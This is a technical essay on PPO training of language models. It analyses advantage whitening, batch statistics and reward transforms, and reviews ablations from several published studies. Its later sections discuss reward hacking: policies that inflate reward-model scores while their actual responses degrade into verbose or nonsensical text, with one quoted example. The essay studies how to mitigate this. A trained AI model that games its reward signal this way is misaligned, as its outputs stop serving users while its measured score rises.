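Advantage whitening is the last rescaling before the policy update. Once GAE has produced an advantage A for each token, the code replaces it with

A′ = (A − m) / (s + ε),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the advantages and ε is again a tiny constant. Unlike the reward whitening in OpenAI's 2019 code, this step doesn't add the mean back. The statistics cover response tokens only, and no gradient flows through them. *VIMPO* (2026), which presents a recent variant of PPO, recomputes them in each optimization step and describes the practice as common.

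A whitened advantage compares a token with the rest of the batch as well as with the critic's prediction. If the four-token response from the earlier example were the whole batch, its advantages of 0.47, 0.48, 0.475 and 0.495 would become −1.07, 0, −0.53 and 1.60. PPO would then make two of its tokens less likely, even though the response did better than the critic predicted at every token. If the batch also contained a second four-token response whose advantages were all −0.52, the mean would fall to −0.02 and s would rise to 0.50. Each token of the first response would then get about +1, and each token of the second would get −1.

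The critic's targets need to be computed before the advantages are whitened. Each target is the return, which equals the raw advantage plus the critic's earlier prediction. For the first token, this is 0.47 + 1.5 = 1.97. Whitening first would give 0.98 + 1.5 = 2.48, which adds two quantities in different units.

With a perfect critic, the advantages would average zero over many responses. In a large batch, a mean far from zero suggests that the critic makes an error on most tokens. For example, it may still be predicting the returns of an older, weaker policy, which makes most advantages positive. Subtracting the mean removes the part of the error that all tokens share, but not the part that differs between prompts.

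### Statistics per minibatch, per device or over the whole batch

Training code can compute m and s over each minibatch, over the responses on each GPU, or over the whole batch. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) pools them across the batch and all GPUs. The paper lists this among the implementation details that worked best in its experiments, but doesn't compare it with local statistics. Pooling takes little communication, since each GPU shares only a count, a sum and a sum of squares.

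As an example of what can go wrong without it, suppose two devices hold three tokens each, and by chance the first device has the better responses.

| Device | Advantage | Whitened on its own device | Whitened over both devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −1.22 | +0.29 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.88 |
| 1 | 1.0 | +1.22 | +1.46 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.22 | −1.46 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.88 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +1.22 | −0.29 |

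With local statistics, the token with an advantage of 0.2 gets a strong push down and the token with −0.2 gets an equally strong push up, whereas with pooled statistics both advantages keep their signs.

Whitening with each device's own statistics mainly adds noise, which can reverse the sign of some advantages. How often this happens depends more on the number of responses per device than on the number of tokens. When λ is close to 1, the score dominates every advantage in a response, so eight responses of 200 tokens provide closer to eight independent values than 1,600. If the responses' advantages follow a normal distribution and the code assigns responses to devices at random, a device with eight responses gives the wrong sign to about 11% of tokens. That falls to 4% with 64 responses and 1.4% with 512. The standard deviation is also off by about 25%, 9% and 3% respectively. The reversed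 tokens mostly have advantages near zero, so they do less damage than the same number of reversals among typical tokens would.

Responses aren't always assigned to devices at random. If the code puts all of a prompt's responses on the same device, and each device handles only a few prompts, local whitening subtracts something close to a per-prompt average, which is a different operation from the one in the formula.

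*REINFORCE++* makes the fullest case for whole-batch statistics. It concerns algorithms without a critic, above all group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples perhaps four or eight responses to each prompt and normalizes their rewards within that group. Each response's reward affects its own group's standard deviation, so an unusually good response shrinks its own advantage. In a group of four, no normalized value can exceed √3, or 1.73, however far one reward stands above the other three. In a batch of 1,024 the limit is 32. An appendix to *REINFORCE++* proves that the group estimate is biased for any finite group, and argues that the bias vanishes as the batch grows. (What the estimate approaches is the advantage divided by a constant, which AdamW largely cancels.)

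The experiments in *REINFORCE++* favor whole-batch statistics but don't isolate their effect. On five sets of competition math problems, a 7-billion-parameter model using Python averaged 24.1% when trained with the version of REINFORCE++ that uses whole-batch statistics, 22.6% with GRPO and 21.9% with PPO with a critic. But that version also computes its KL penalty differently from GRPO and lacks PPO's critic. ScaleRL, a set of ablations that took 16,000 GPU-hours, compared whole-batch and group normalization more directly. According to *REINFORCE++*, whole-batch normalization was slightly better in those ablations in both compute efficiency and final performance.

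This is evidence about where to take the statistics, not about whether PPO needs whitening. In the simplest form of REINFORCE++, with one response per prompt, the batch mean is the only baseline, so without it every response with a positive reward would become more likely. PPO gets its baseline from the critic.

### What whitening cancels

Whitening removes the effect of a constant factor on every per-token reward from the policy loss once the critic has adjusted. Jiacheng Liu's redundancy argument is based on this. Whitening also removes the effect of a constant added to every score, even before the critic has learned it, if λ is 1 and the full constant reaches every token.

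Whitening doesn't cancel a rescaling of the scores alone, because the KL penalty doesn't shrink with them. Suppose response A has a score of 3.0 and a total penalty of 0.5, and response B has a score of 2.0 and a penalty of 0.1. Their net rewards are 2.5 and 1.9, and if the critic predicts the average, the whitened advantages are +1 for A and −1 for B. Dividing the scores by 4 before subtracting the penalties gives net rewards of 0.25 and 0.40, so the whitened advantages become −1 for A and +1 for B. Whitening restores the size of the advantages but not their order, so the scale of the scores relative to β matters as much as it did without whitening. Whitening can't undo the effect of clipping the scores either, because clipping also changes which responses are better than others.

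All this assumes that the KL penalty is part of the reward. Some algorithms, including the version of REINFORCE++ for reasoning tasks, put it in the loss as a separate term. Dividing the advantages by s then has the same effect as multiplying the penalty's coefficient by s, apart from changing the overall size of the update. If s falls from 1 to 0.1 during training, the penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the raw advantages. The same applies to an entropy bonus and to the language-modeling loss in PPO-max.

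Whitening the advantages does not rescale the critic's loss, which is still the squared error in reward units. Multiplying the rewards by 10 therefore multiplies the critic's loss by 100 but leaves the whitened policy loss unchanged. If the policy and critic share a network, this changes which loss dominates the shared weights. With separate networks, AdamW cancels much of the difference in gradient size, but the critic's predictions still have to move ten times as far.

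Value clipping limits how far the critic's predictions can move in each batch, so the distance they have to cover matters more. Kazemnejad and colleagues give correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, and use a clipping range of 0.2. Their critic could cross the entire reward range in about five batches, but would need about 50 with rewards of 0 and 10.

Cancelling a scale isn't always desirable, because developers sometimes choose the scale on purpose. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) describes a reward that subtracts up to α from correct answers according to their length, so that a small α should mean gentle pressure to be brief. If every response to a prompt is correct, the rewards lie between 1 − α and 1. For a uniform spread, the standard deviation is α/√12, and the shortest response gets a normalized advantage of

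(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3,

whatever α is. In a test with normalization, responses became shorter quickly and accuracy fell with them. That calculation uses statistics for a single prompt. In a large mixed batch, the prompts with some wrong answers keep s from shrinking to the size of α, so the cancellation is only partial until the model gets nearly everything right.

### A large gain at a small batch size

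The best-known evidence for advantage whitening is an ablation in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). Xu, Fu and colleagues started from the PPO code in DeepSpeed-Chat, an open-source RLHF system, and added three changes one after another. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama model on the programming problems of APPS and CodeContest. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. In the table, each PPO row keeps the changes above it. The dialogue column gives the average score from a reward model that was not used in training. The APPS columns give the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved, and the CodeContest column gives the share that at least one of 1,000 programs solved.

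| Setting | HH-RLHF score | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage whitening | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

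On dialogue, whitening barely mattered. PPO had already raised the score by 0.174, and whitening added 0.010.

On the APPS code benchmark, plain PPO lowered the introductory pass rate from the supervised model's 38.6% to 18.0%, and whitening brought it back to 38.1%. With whitening, pass rates on the harder problems ended slightly above the supervised model's. The larger batch made PPO clearly worth running on APPS. Xu and colleagues use 512 responses by default, and in separate runs with a 13-billion-parameter model, pass rates rose with batch size at all three levels of difficulty.

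A 20-point difference is too large to come from the choice of test problems, but it could partly come from chance variation between training runs, since the ablation has only one figure per setting. Xu and colleagues' CodeContest results give some idea of the noise. The larger batch lowered the pass rate from 6.8% to 5.1% when they allowed ten programs per problem, but raised it when they allowed 1,000.

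The order of the changes limits the conclusion more than the noise does. Whitening was added at 64 responses per batch, before the batch size was increased to 512. No run used the larger batch without whitening, so the ablation can't show whether whitening still helps at that size.

### The case against whitening

Two years later, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, advised removing the step by default, for two reasons. First, as the policy approaches the best it can do, advantages should shrink toward zero and the updates should shrink with them. Dividing by s prevents this by returning every batch to the same scale, which turns small estimation errors into a large training signal. Second, subtracting the mean reverses the sign of any positive advantage smaller than the mean, which they say hampers exploration.

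The first argument is easy to quantify in their setting, where rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a share p of the responses is correct and the critic predicts p everywhere, then s = √(p(1 − p)).

| Share correct | s | Correct response, raw | Wrong response, raw | Correct response, whitened | Wrong response, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
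| 90% | 0.30 | +0.10 | −0.90 | +0.33 | −3.0 |
| 99% | 0.10 | +0.01 | −0.99 | +0.10 | −9.9 |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | +0.001 | −0.999 | +0.03 | −31.6 |

The raw advantages never exceed 1 in size, but the whitened ones grow without limit as failures become rare. Most of this growth reflects real failures, which whitening weights more heavily as they become rarer. In a batch with no failures, however, the advantages differ between tokens only because of the critic's small errors, and whitening scales this noise up to the size of a normal update. At 99.9% correct, about 36% of batches of 1,024 responses contain no failures.

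Qi and colleagues tested the change on 1,460 math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, could already solve. They call this a sanity test because a sound training method should bring the reward on such a small set close to 100%. Each of the 1,500 iterations used 1,024 responses, split into four minibatches. To watch for overfitting, they also measured accuracy on AIME 2025, a high-school math competition.

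They built up their method in steps, keeping each change as they went, and removed whitening fourth. By then three other parts of the method had changed:

1. DPPO had replaced PPO's objective. PPO lets a token's probability change by a fixed proportion before the clip takes effect, while DPPO lets it change by a fixed amount. With a limit of 0.2 in both cases, a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise to 0.012 under PPO and to 0.21 under DPPO.
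2. An arctangent function kept the critic's predictions between 0 and 1. An ordinary critic had produced values outside that range and made training unstable.
3. The critic learned from the final reward itself, instead of a target that partly depended on its own earlier predictions.

Removing whitening from this setup left the training reward about the same and improved accuracy on AIME. The raw advantages stayed in a small, stable range, while the whitened ones kept growing, as expected from the table. Qi and colleagues plot these results but don't give numbers for the differences. They designed the test to cause overfitting, and the benefit they found was that removing whitening reduced it.

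Qi and colleagues repeated the comparison on about 40,300 math problems, starting from a version of their method in which the critic also sees the correct answer. Putting whitening back made the advantages grow again, though less than in the sanity test, and removing it brought only modest gains. They suggest that the effect was small because training had not fully converged. They saw larger improvements with 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models, but those results don't isolate the effect of whitening, because the baseline also had an unbounded critic. On one of the two models, that baseline stopped improving after about 100 steps, which either whitening or the unbounded critic could have caused.

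Plain PPO, with whitening on, collapsed at the start of the sanity test. Qi and colleagues fixed the collapse by changing the objective to DPPO's, but they never tried PPO without whitening, so their results don't show what removing it would do for plain PPO. They acknowledge that their evidence covers only math and rubric-based rewards, and that their method needs rewards with a known range.

A second ablation, from *VASPO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), does use PPO's clipped objective. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math problems and on logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. Their critic takes a reference solution as input along with the policy's response. They then use a copy of the policy that is also given the solution to scale some positive advantages up or down by as much as 20%. Adding whitening after that step lowered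 average accuracy from 56.3% to 54.4% in math and from 60.8% to 58.2% on the puzzles, and accuracy fell on all four math benchmarks and all four puzzle sizes. The model scored 53.1% in math before training, so whitening removed more than half the gain.

Like Qi and colleagues, Wu and colleagues blame sign reversals, but they don't report how many signs changed. They also didn't try dividing by s without subtracting the mean, which would keep every sign. The eight drops are weaker evidence than they look, because each domain's four scores come from the same pair of models, so one unlucky training run could lower all four.

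Sign reversals may not do much harm. Subtracting a constant from every advantage doesn't change the average gradient on the first step after sampling, just as the constant error of a critic that starts at zero doesn't. A reversed sign on one token therefore adds noise but doesn't by itself push the policy in the wrong direction. It can do that on later steps with the same batch, when the policy no longer matches the one that generated the responses, but the effect should be limited because both teams take only four steps per batch.

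### How much AdamW already does

Unless the advantages collapse quickly, using them raw doesn't by itself make updates fade nearly as much as Qi and colleagues' argument implies. PPO code for language models usually relies on AdamW, which divides each update by a running estimate of gradient size. With a common setting, which Kazemnejad and colleagues also use, this estimate reaches back about 1,000 steps, and the sanity test had 6,000. If the gradients shrank steadily to a tenth of their original size over those 6,000 steps, the estimate would shrink too, and the updates would end at about half their original size instead of a tenth.

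AdamW can't replace whitening, or reproduce its faults, when the scale of the advantages jumps from one batch to the next. In the run that is 99.9% correct, raw advantages give a tiny gradient after a batch without failures. AdamW divides it by a running estimate of gradient size that includes the much larger gradients from batches with failures, so the step stays small, whereas whitening would have made it full-sized. Near the end of training, this is the biggest difference between the two methods, and it favors raw advantages.

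Earlier in training, sudden changes of scale can favor whitening. Suppose 3 of every 64 programs pass their tests. With 64 responses per batch, the number that pass varies enough that s typically changes by about 27% from batch to batch. With 1,024 responses, s changes by only about 7%, so dividing by it is close to dividing by a constant, which AdamW mostly cancels. AdamW never subtracts a mean, however, so it leaves the critic's shared error in place at any batch size.

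### Why the ablations disagree

The obvious difference between the studies is the reward range, which is 0 to 10 for Xu and colleagues' code tasks and 0 to 1 for the two teams in 2026. This probably explains little by itself, because AdamW largely cancels a constant factor of ten. It could matter indirectly, because the critic's predictions may have to change ten times as much. Xu and colleagues also clip the critic's loss, which would slow the critic further if the limit is tight.

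That would make the critic's shared error larger and longer-lasting, and the error enters unwhitened advantages. In the earlier batch, where 3 of 64 programs pass, the true average is 0.47. If the critic predicts 2 for every program, the passing programs get raw advantages of +8 and the 61 failures get −2. If the programs are equally long, the downward pushes add up to five times the upward ones, and with so few responses they cancel poorly. Whitening gives +4.5 and −0.2, the same values it would give if the critic had predicted 0.47.

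The learning rates also suggest that Xu and colleagues had a weaker critic than Qi and colleagues. Xu and colleagues' critic had half the learning rate of their policy, whereas Qi and colleagues' critic had ten times the learning rate of theirs. The 2026 critics had other help too. Qi and colleagues limited their critic's predictions to the possible rewards. Wu and colleagues pretrained their critic for two epochs, then updated it on each new batch before computing that batch's advantages. For code, Xu and colleagues had no reward model to copy a critic from. They normalize the critic's values by default but don't specify whether they did so for the 64-response baseline. Whitening has a lot to correct when the critic is weak, but with a good critic, subtracting the mean removes little except sampling noise.

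Batch size and the stage of training fit this account. The large benefit came with 64 responses per batch on problems the model usually failed, while the harm in the sanity test came with 1,024 responses on problems it almost always solved. Between those extremes, s changes little, from 0.4 when 20% or 80% of answers are correct to 0.5 when half are. The modest effect on 40,300 problems roughly fits this pattern. *Part I* found that small deviations caused trouble on easy problems, but that the deviation stayed fairly high on hard ones.

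This explanation remains untested because the studies differ in several ways at once, including the model, task and objective. The most useful experiment still to be run is Xu and colleagues' code experiment with 512 responses and no whitening. Most of the drop to 18% should disappear if batch noise caused it. If the critic caused it, much of the drop should remain, and subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation should be enough to fix it.

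For PPO with a learned reward model, the near-optimum problem should be milder, because scores have no ceiling where every response earns the same reward and s falls toward zero. But reward-model scores are noisy, and dividing by a local deviation can amplify the noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus an error. When the responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of their spread is error, and dividing by that spread gives the error as much weight as a real difference in quality gets on other prompts. With a Bradley-Terry-type reward model, removing the division raised win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard and made responses more varied. With sparse, noise-free rewards, it made little difference. Those runs used GRPO, which computes a separate deviation for each prompt. Whole-batch and running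 statistics avoid this problem.

Direct measurements for this case are scarce. Zheng and colleagues' chat runs tested advantage whitening together with clipping, so they don't isolate its effect. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, note that the TRL library whitens advantages in PPO and describes this as important. Their own algorithm, which has no equivalent step, reached rewards similar to PPO's on Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF. However, it replaces PPO's whole policy objective, so the similar rewards are weak evidence about whitening. The remaining evidence is the increase from 0.706 to 0.716 in Xu and colleagues' dialogue runs, at a batch size where whitening should have helped most.

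## Mean-and-deviation normalization compared with bounded rewards

Subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation is an affine map, which only shifts and rescales the scores. The gap between scores of 6 and 10 still equals the gap between 2 and 6 after normalization. A policy that can inflate its score therefore keeps getting more reward by inflating it further. Some developers instead pass scores through a curve that flattens at the top, so that beyond some point a higher score adds almost nothing to the reward.

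Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared both kinds of transform in one PPO setup. For a raw score r, the policy received one of these:

- **Running normalization:** (r − μ)/s, with a running mean μ and standard deviation s.
- **Clipping:** clip(r, μ − s, μ + s), which leaves the score in raw units.
- **Min-max:** (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min), with the lowest and highest scores so far.
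- **Log-sigmoid:** log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the 85th percentile of the supervised model's scores on the same prompt.
- **Centered sigmoid:** σ(r − r_ref), averaged over several of the supervised model's responses to the same prompt.

The centered sigmoid is the paper's own method, called Preference as Reward (PAR). Its value is the probability, predicted by the Bradley-Terry formula, that a labeler would prefer the new response to the supervised model's.

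The table shows each transform applied to raw scores of 2, 6 and 10, with a reference score of 1 for both sigmoid methods. The running mean is 4, the standard deviation is 2, and scores so far have ranged from −6 to 10. The last column is the gain in transformed reward when the raw score rises from 6 to 10, divided by β = 0.005, the KL coefficient in these experiments. This is the increase in KL divergence at which the added penalty would equal the gain.

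| Transform | Score 2 | Score 6 | Score 10 | Gain, 2 to 6 | Gain, 6 to 10 | Divergence the second gain pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 800 nats |
| Running normalization | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 400 nats |
| Clipping | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-max | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50 nats |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.313 | −0.007 | −0.0001 | 0.307 | 0.0066 | 1.3 nats |
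| Centered sigmoid | 0.731 | 0.993 | 0.9999 | 0.262 | 0.0066 | 1.3 nats |

### One epoch of training, and two

Fu and colleagues used Google's small open model Gemma2-2B and trained on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 43,000 from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Their reward model agreed with about 70% of the test labels. The critic started as a copy of the reward model, and the code whitened advantages and clipped the critic's loss. DeepSeek-V3 judged the policy's responses against the supervised model's, with each pair presented in both orders.

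The next table gives results at the end of one epoch of PPO and at the checkpoint with the highest win rate during that epoch. The AlpacaEval columns show length-controlled win rates against the supervised model.

| Reward | AlpacaEval, end of epoch | MT-Bench, end of epoch | Length, supervised model = 1 | AlpacaEval, best checkpoint | MT-Bench, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, no PPO | 50.0% | 4.56 | 1.0 | – | – |
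| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2.2 | 70.5% | 4.94 |
| Running normalization | 0.03% | 1.51 | 3.5 | 69.9% | 4.90 |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3.4 | 70.6% | 4.92 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1.3 | 69.0% | 4.81 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1.7 | 72.2% | 4.89 |
| Centered sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1.3 | 69.4% | 4.93 |

Running normalization did not prevent the collapse. In the runs with raw, normalized, clipped and log-sigmoid scores, Fu and colleagues saw reward hacking begin once the average raw score reached about 6. One policy trained on raw scores answered a request for slides about chip design with ornate nonsense, telling the user to "fuse captivating cosmic threads". With min-max and the centered sigmoid, the average raw score stayed below 6 and the win rate did not collapse.

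Fu and colleagues count the log-sigmoid among the failures, but its policy scored far above the collapsed ones, close to the supervised model on AlpacaEval and above it on MT-Bench. The order of the top two methods, the centered sigmoid and min-max, is also uncertain. Min-max trails by 3.8 points on AlpacaEval, but the choice of 805 prompts alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 points, and there is only one score per method.

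The best checkpoints from every method have nearly the same win rates, from 69.0% to 72.2%, and the centered sigmoid's is lower than the raw score's. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't improve peak performance. It gives developers a longer period in which to stop training, which is most useful when they can't have a judge evaluate many checkpoints. They can't use the reward model's scores to decide when to stop, because the scores keep rising as the responses get worse.

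Fu and colleagues then trained for two epochs with the three methods that had done best on the benchmarks: the centered sigmoid, min-max, and WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models rather than transforming the scores. Only the centered sigmoid kept a high win rate through the second epoch. It also resisted reward hacking in a one-epoch comparison on HH-RLHF.

### Limits that move with the policy

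Clipping removes the reward for raising a score from 6 to 10 in the worked example, yet the clipped run collapsed as badly as any. This is probably because the clipping limits depend on the running mean. Once the policy's average score rises to 8, the limits move from 2 and 6 to 6 and 10, and the step from 6 to 10 is again worth 4 points. The policy can therefore keep raising its score indefinitely, as long as it doesn't get too far ahead of its recent scores. Clipping at fixed raw scores would have stopped this, but the comparison didn't include it.

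Min-max rewards also stay between 0 and 1, but for a given minimum and maximum, the map from score to reward is affine. Raising a score from 6 to 10 therefore adds as much reward as raising it from 2 to 6. If the policy writes a response that scores 14, this becomes the new maximum and earns a reward of 1, while the reward for a score of 10 falls to 0.8. The policy can always gain by exceeding the current maximum, so bounding rewards is not enough to remove the incentive to seek extreme scores. The reward curve also has to flatten at scores that stay fixed while the policy improves. The centered sigmoid does this because its reference scores come from the supervised model.

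Advantage whitening can undo the flattening from a fixed curve. Suppose a batch has only two responses, with raw scores of 6 and 10, and the critic predicts their average. Their sigmoid rewards differ by 0.0066, but whitening turns the advantages into −1 and +1, as it would with the raw scores. Qi and colleagues objected to whitening on similar grounds, because it magnifies small differences late in training.

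If a batch contains responses that score 2, 6 and 10, their whitened advantages are −1.41, 0.68 and 0.73 with bounded rewards, compared with −1.22, 0 and 1.22 with raw scores. With bounded rewards, PPO therefore mostly learns to avoid the poor response and hardly distinguishes the other two. Bounding the rewards also makes the KL penalty matter more. If the response scoring 10 has a log-probability ratio 2 nats higher than the one scoring 6, its extra penalty of 0.010 exceeds its lead of 0.0066 and reverses their order.

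### The log-sigmoid and its reference score

The log-sigmoid comes from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024). They asked which increasing function of the score PPO should maximize, given that all of them rank responses identically. They wanted the policy to match the distribution of responses the supervised model would write if it wrote only good ones. By Bayes' rule, this distribution is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·p(good|x,y). Developers can raise the second factor to the power 1/β to strengthen or weaken its effect.

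This matches PPO's optimum under a KL penalty, π_ref(y|x)·exp(R/β), when R = log p(good|x,y). If "good" means that a labeler would prefer the response to a reference response, the Bradley-Terry formula gives p(good) = σ(r − r_ref), so the reward becomes log σ(r − r_ref).

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by 1.01. A reward model probably can't distinguish such responses reliably, so the larger factor mostly amplifies error. But the factor depends heavily on β. With Fu and colleagues' β of 0.005, even the log-sigmoid multiplies the odds by about 6.

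The logarithm also makes sense when a developer combines two reward models. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has 45% on one and 99% on the other. Their summed raw scores are equal, but summed log-sigmoids favor the first response by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1. If the two judgments are independent, the summed log-sigmoids equal the log of the probability that a response is good in both respects.

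In their PPO runs, Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 policy with 220-million-parameter reward models for 20,000 steps on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The reference for each helpfulness prompt was the 85th percentile of reward, estimated from 64 responses by the supervised model. For harmlessness, the reference was a variation on "I can't answer that". They evaluated the results with two models not used in training, a prompted PaLM 2 model and a larger reward model. The log-sigmoid gave better win rates than raw scores at a given divergence, both on each goal separately and on the two combined. Policies trained on the raw sum got worse at high divergence, a sign of reward hacking.

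This result is more favorable to the log-sigmoid than the one Fu and colleagues reported. The two studies differ in model, data and KL coefficient, but the formulas suggest some reasons why the log-sigmoid did worse than the centered sigmoid in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Both curves flatten almost identically above their references, but the log-sigmoid's reference is higher, so it flattens at higher raw scores. If the supervised model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the 85th percentile is about 2 points above their mean. With a reference of 3 instead of 1, raising the raw score from 6 to 10 increases the transformed reward by 0.048 instead of 0.0066. At β = 0.005, an increase of 0.048 offsets the KL penalty for nearly 10 nats of divergence.

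Below the reference, the log-sigmoid is nearly linear with a slope of 1, so a response that scores 10 points below the reference gets a reward of about −10. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, and its rewards never fall below 0. These bounds protect the critic from large negative targets, but they also mean the policy gains little reward for improving very poor responses. Raising a score from 9 to 5 points below the reference adds about 4 to the log-sigmoid and only 0.0066 to the sigmoid. Wang and colleagues regard the pressure to fix poor responses as one of their method's main advantages. Running the log-sigmoid with the centered sigmoid's lower reference would show whether the percentile or the long negative tail caused the difference.

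### Whether a larger KL coefficient would do the same

With β = 0.005 and raw scores, a one-point gain offsets the penalty for 200 nats of divergence. Huang and colleagues used a coefficient ten times as large. The runs on raw and normalized scores might therefore have collapsed only because the KL penalty was too weak. If so, the centered sigmoid would be a more complicated way to get the effect of a larger β.

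The min-max run is an indirect test. Because min-max is affine, dividing by a range of 16 has the same effect on the optimum as keeping raw scores and raising β from 0.005 to 0.08. Running normalization with a standard deviation of 2 is equivalent to raising β only to 0.01. The actual ranges and standard deviations may differ, but the range is always larger than the standard deviation, usually several times larger. The two runs with the lightest penalties collapsed, while the one with the heavier penalty reached a win rate of 67%, which fits the difference in penalty strength. A well-chosen β on raw scores would probably have closed most of the gap over one epoch. Min-max rewards also keep the critic's targets small, which could have helped, so a run on raw scores with β = 0.08 would be a cleaner test.

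The second epoch gives a reason to doubt that tuning β can fully replace the curve, because min-max failed there and the centered sigmoid did not. Raising β reduces the KL divergence that each gain in score justifies by the same factor. On raw scores, β would have to be about 3 for the step from 6 to 10 to justify only 1.3 nats, and the step from 2 to 6 would then also justify only 1.3 nats. With the centered sigmoid at β = 0.005, the step from 2 to 6 justifies 52 nats. The centered sigmoid therefore lets the policy move a long way to become clearly better than the supervised model, but gives little reward for moving further.

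Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by repeating their runs with several KL coefficients. For helpfulness and harmlessness combined, the log-sigmoid was substantially better than raw scores at every level of divergence, so no choice of β made up the difference. Part of that gain came from a better way of combining the two rewards, but the log-sigmoid also did better in their single-reward runs. The log-sigmoid is a different curve from the centered sigmoid, but it flattens in the same way at the top.

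There is also a theoretical limit to what β can do. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, so that the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose one in a trillion of the supervised model's responses scores a million points by mistake. A policy that writes such responses one time in a thousand diverges from the supervised model by only 0.02 nats, but its average score is 1,000 points higher. The penalty would outweigh that gain only if β were above 50,000. With a sigmoid, the same change adds at most 0.001 to the average reward, so a β of about 0.05 would cancel it.

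Real reward models can't produce unlimited scores, because the score is a linear function of the network's final vector and most language models normalize that vector's length. The argument therefore applies in practice only if errors look heavy-tailed over the range of scores a policy can reach.

### Do bounded rewards work by reducing variance?

Fu and colleagues instead attribute their results to bounded rewards making the returns less variable and so easier for the critic to predict. The critic's loss was smaller and steadier with bounded rewards. The smaller loss is weak evidence for their explanation, because the loss scales with the square of the rewards. The steadiness is better evidence, because rescaling the rewards wouldn't by itself stop the loss from growing.

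The theorem on returns shows that if every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². It doesn't cover the experiments, which use γ = 1 and so make this bound infinite. However, the score lies between 0 and 1 and enters the return only once, so its variance can't exceed 0.25. The KL penalty adds its own variance, which has no such limit.

Low variance can't be the whole explanation. Running normalization keeps the variance of the scores near 1 as long as the statistics keep up with the policy, and the run that used it still collapsed. Reducing the variance from 1 to 0.25 only halves the typical size of the rewards, and advantage whitening and AdamW largely cancel such a constant factor. The shape of the curve is a more plausible cause.

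An earlier version of the paper also included a theorem to justify using a sigmoid. The theorem requires the average reward for each response to be exactly σ(r − r_ref). It needs some restriction like this because half a sigmoid is also increasing and bounded, and gives gradients with a quarter of the variance. The sigmoid is the only deterministic reward that meets the requirement. The alternatives are all noisy versions of it, such as a reward that is 1 with probability σ(r − r_ref) and 0 otherwise. The theorem therefore shows that the sigmoid is better than noisy versions of itself, but it doesn't compare the sigmoid with min-max, the log-sigmoid or any other curve.

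### Where the curve flattens

Unlike an affine map, a sigmoid needs a sensible reference score. If a reward model scores every response to a prompt 10 points higher, scores of 2, 6 and 10 become 12, 16 and 20. An uncentered sigmoid maps all three to within 0.00001 of 1, leaving the policy almost nothing to learn from. Fu and colleagues found that a sigmoid without references did much worse than the centered one. Using one supervised response per prompt as a reference gave results similar to using ten.

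*SHIFT* (2026) reports the same problem in training video-generation models. Its reward model is a classifier with an unbounded output, and passing that output through a sigmoid left almost no variation among the rewards and stalled training. Training on the raw outputs worked better, with the advantages clipped for stability. The sigmoid was not centered on a reference score, so this result is stronger evidence for centering than against a centered sigmoid. It does show that training can stall when the curve flattens too early.

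The sigmoid may have flattened too late in the runs of Fu and colleagues. They compared the preference probability implied by the reward model's scores with the win rate that DeepSeek-V3 measured. The two rose together until the predicted probability reached about 0.8, after which the win rate fell. With a single reference, a probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference score. The sigmoid's slope there is still almost two thirds of its maximum, and it doesn't fall to a tenth of the maximum until 3.6 points. The reward therefore still clearly favors raising scores into the range where the reward model is no longer informative. Multiplying r − r_ref by a constant above 1 would flatten the curve sooner, but the right constant would depend on the scale of each reward model's scores.

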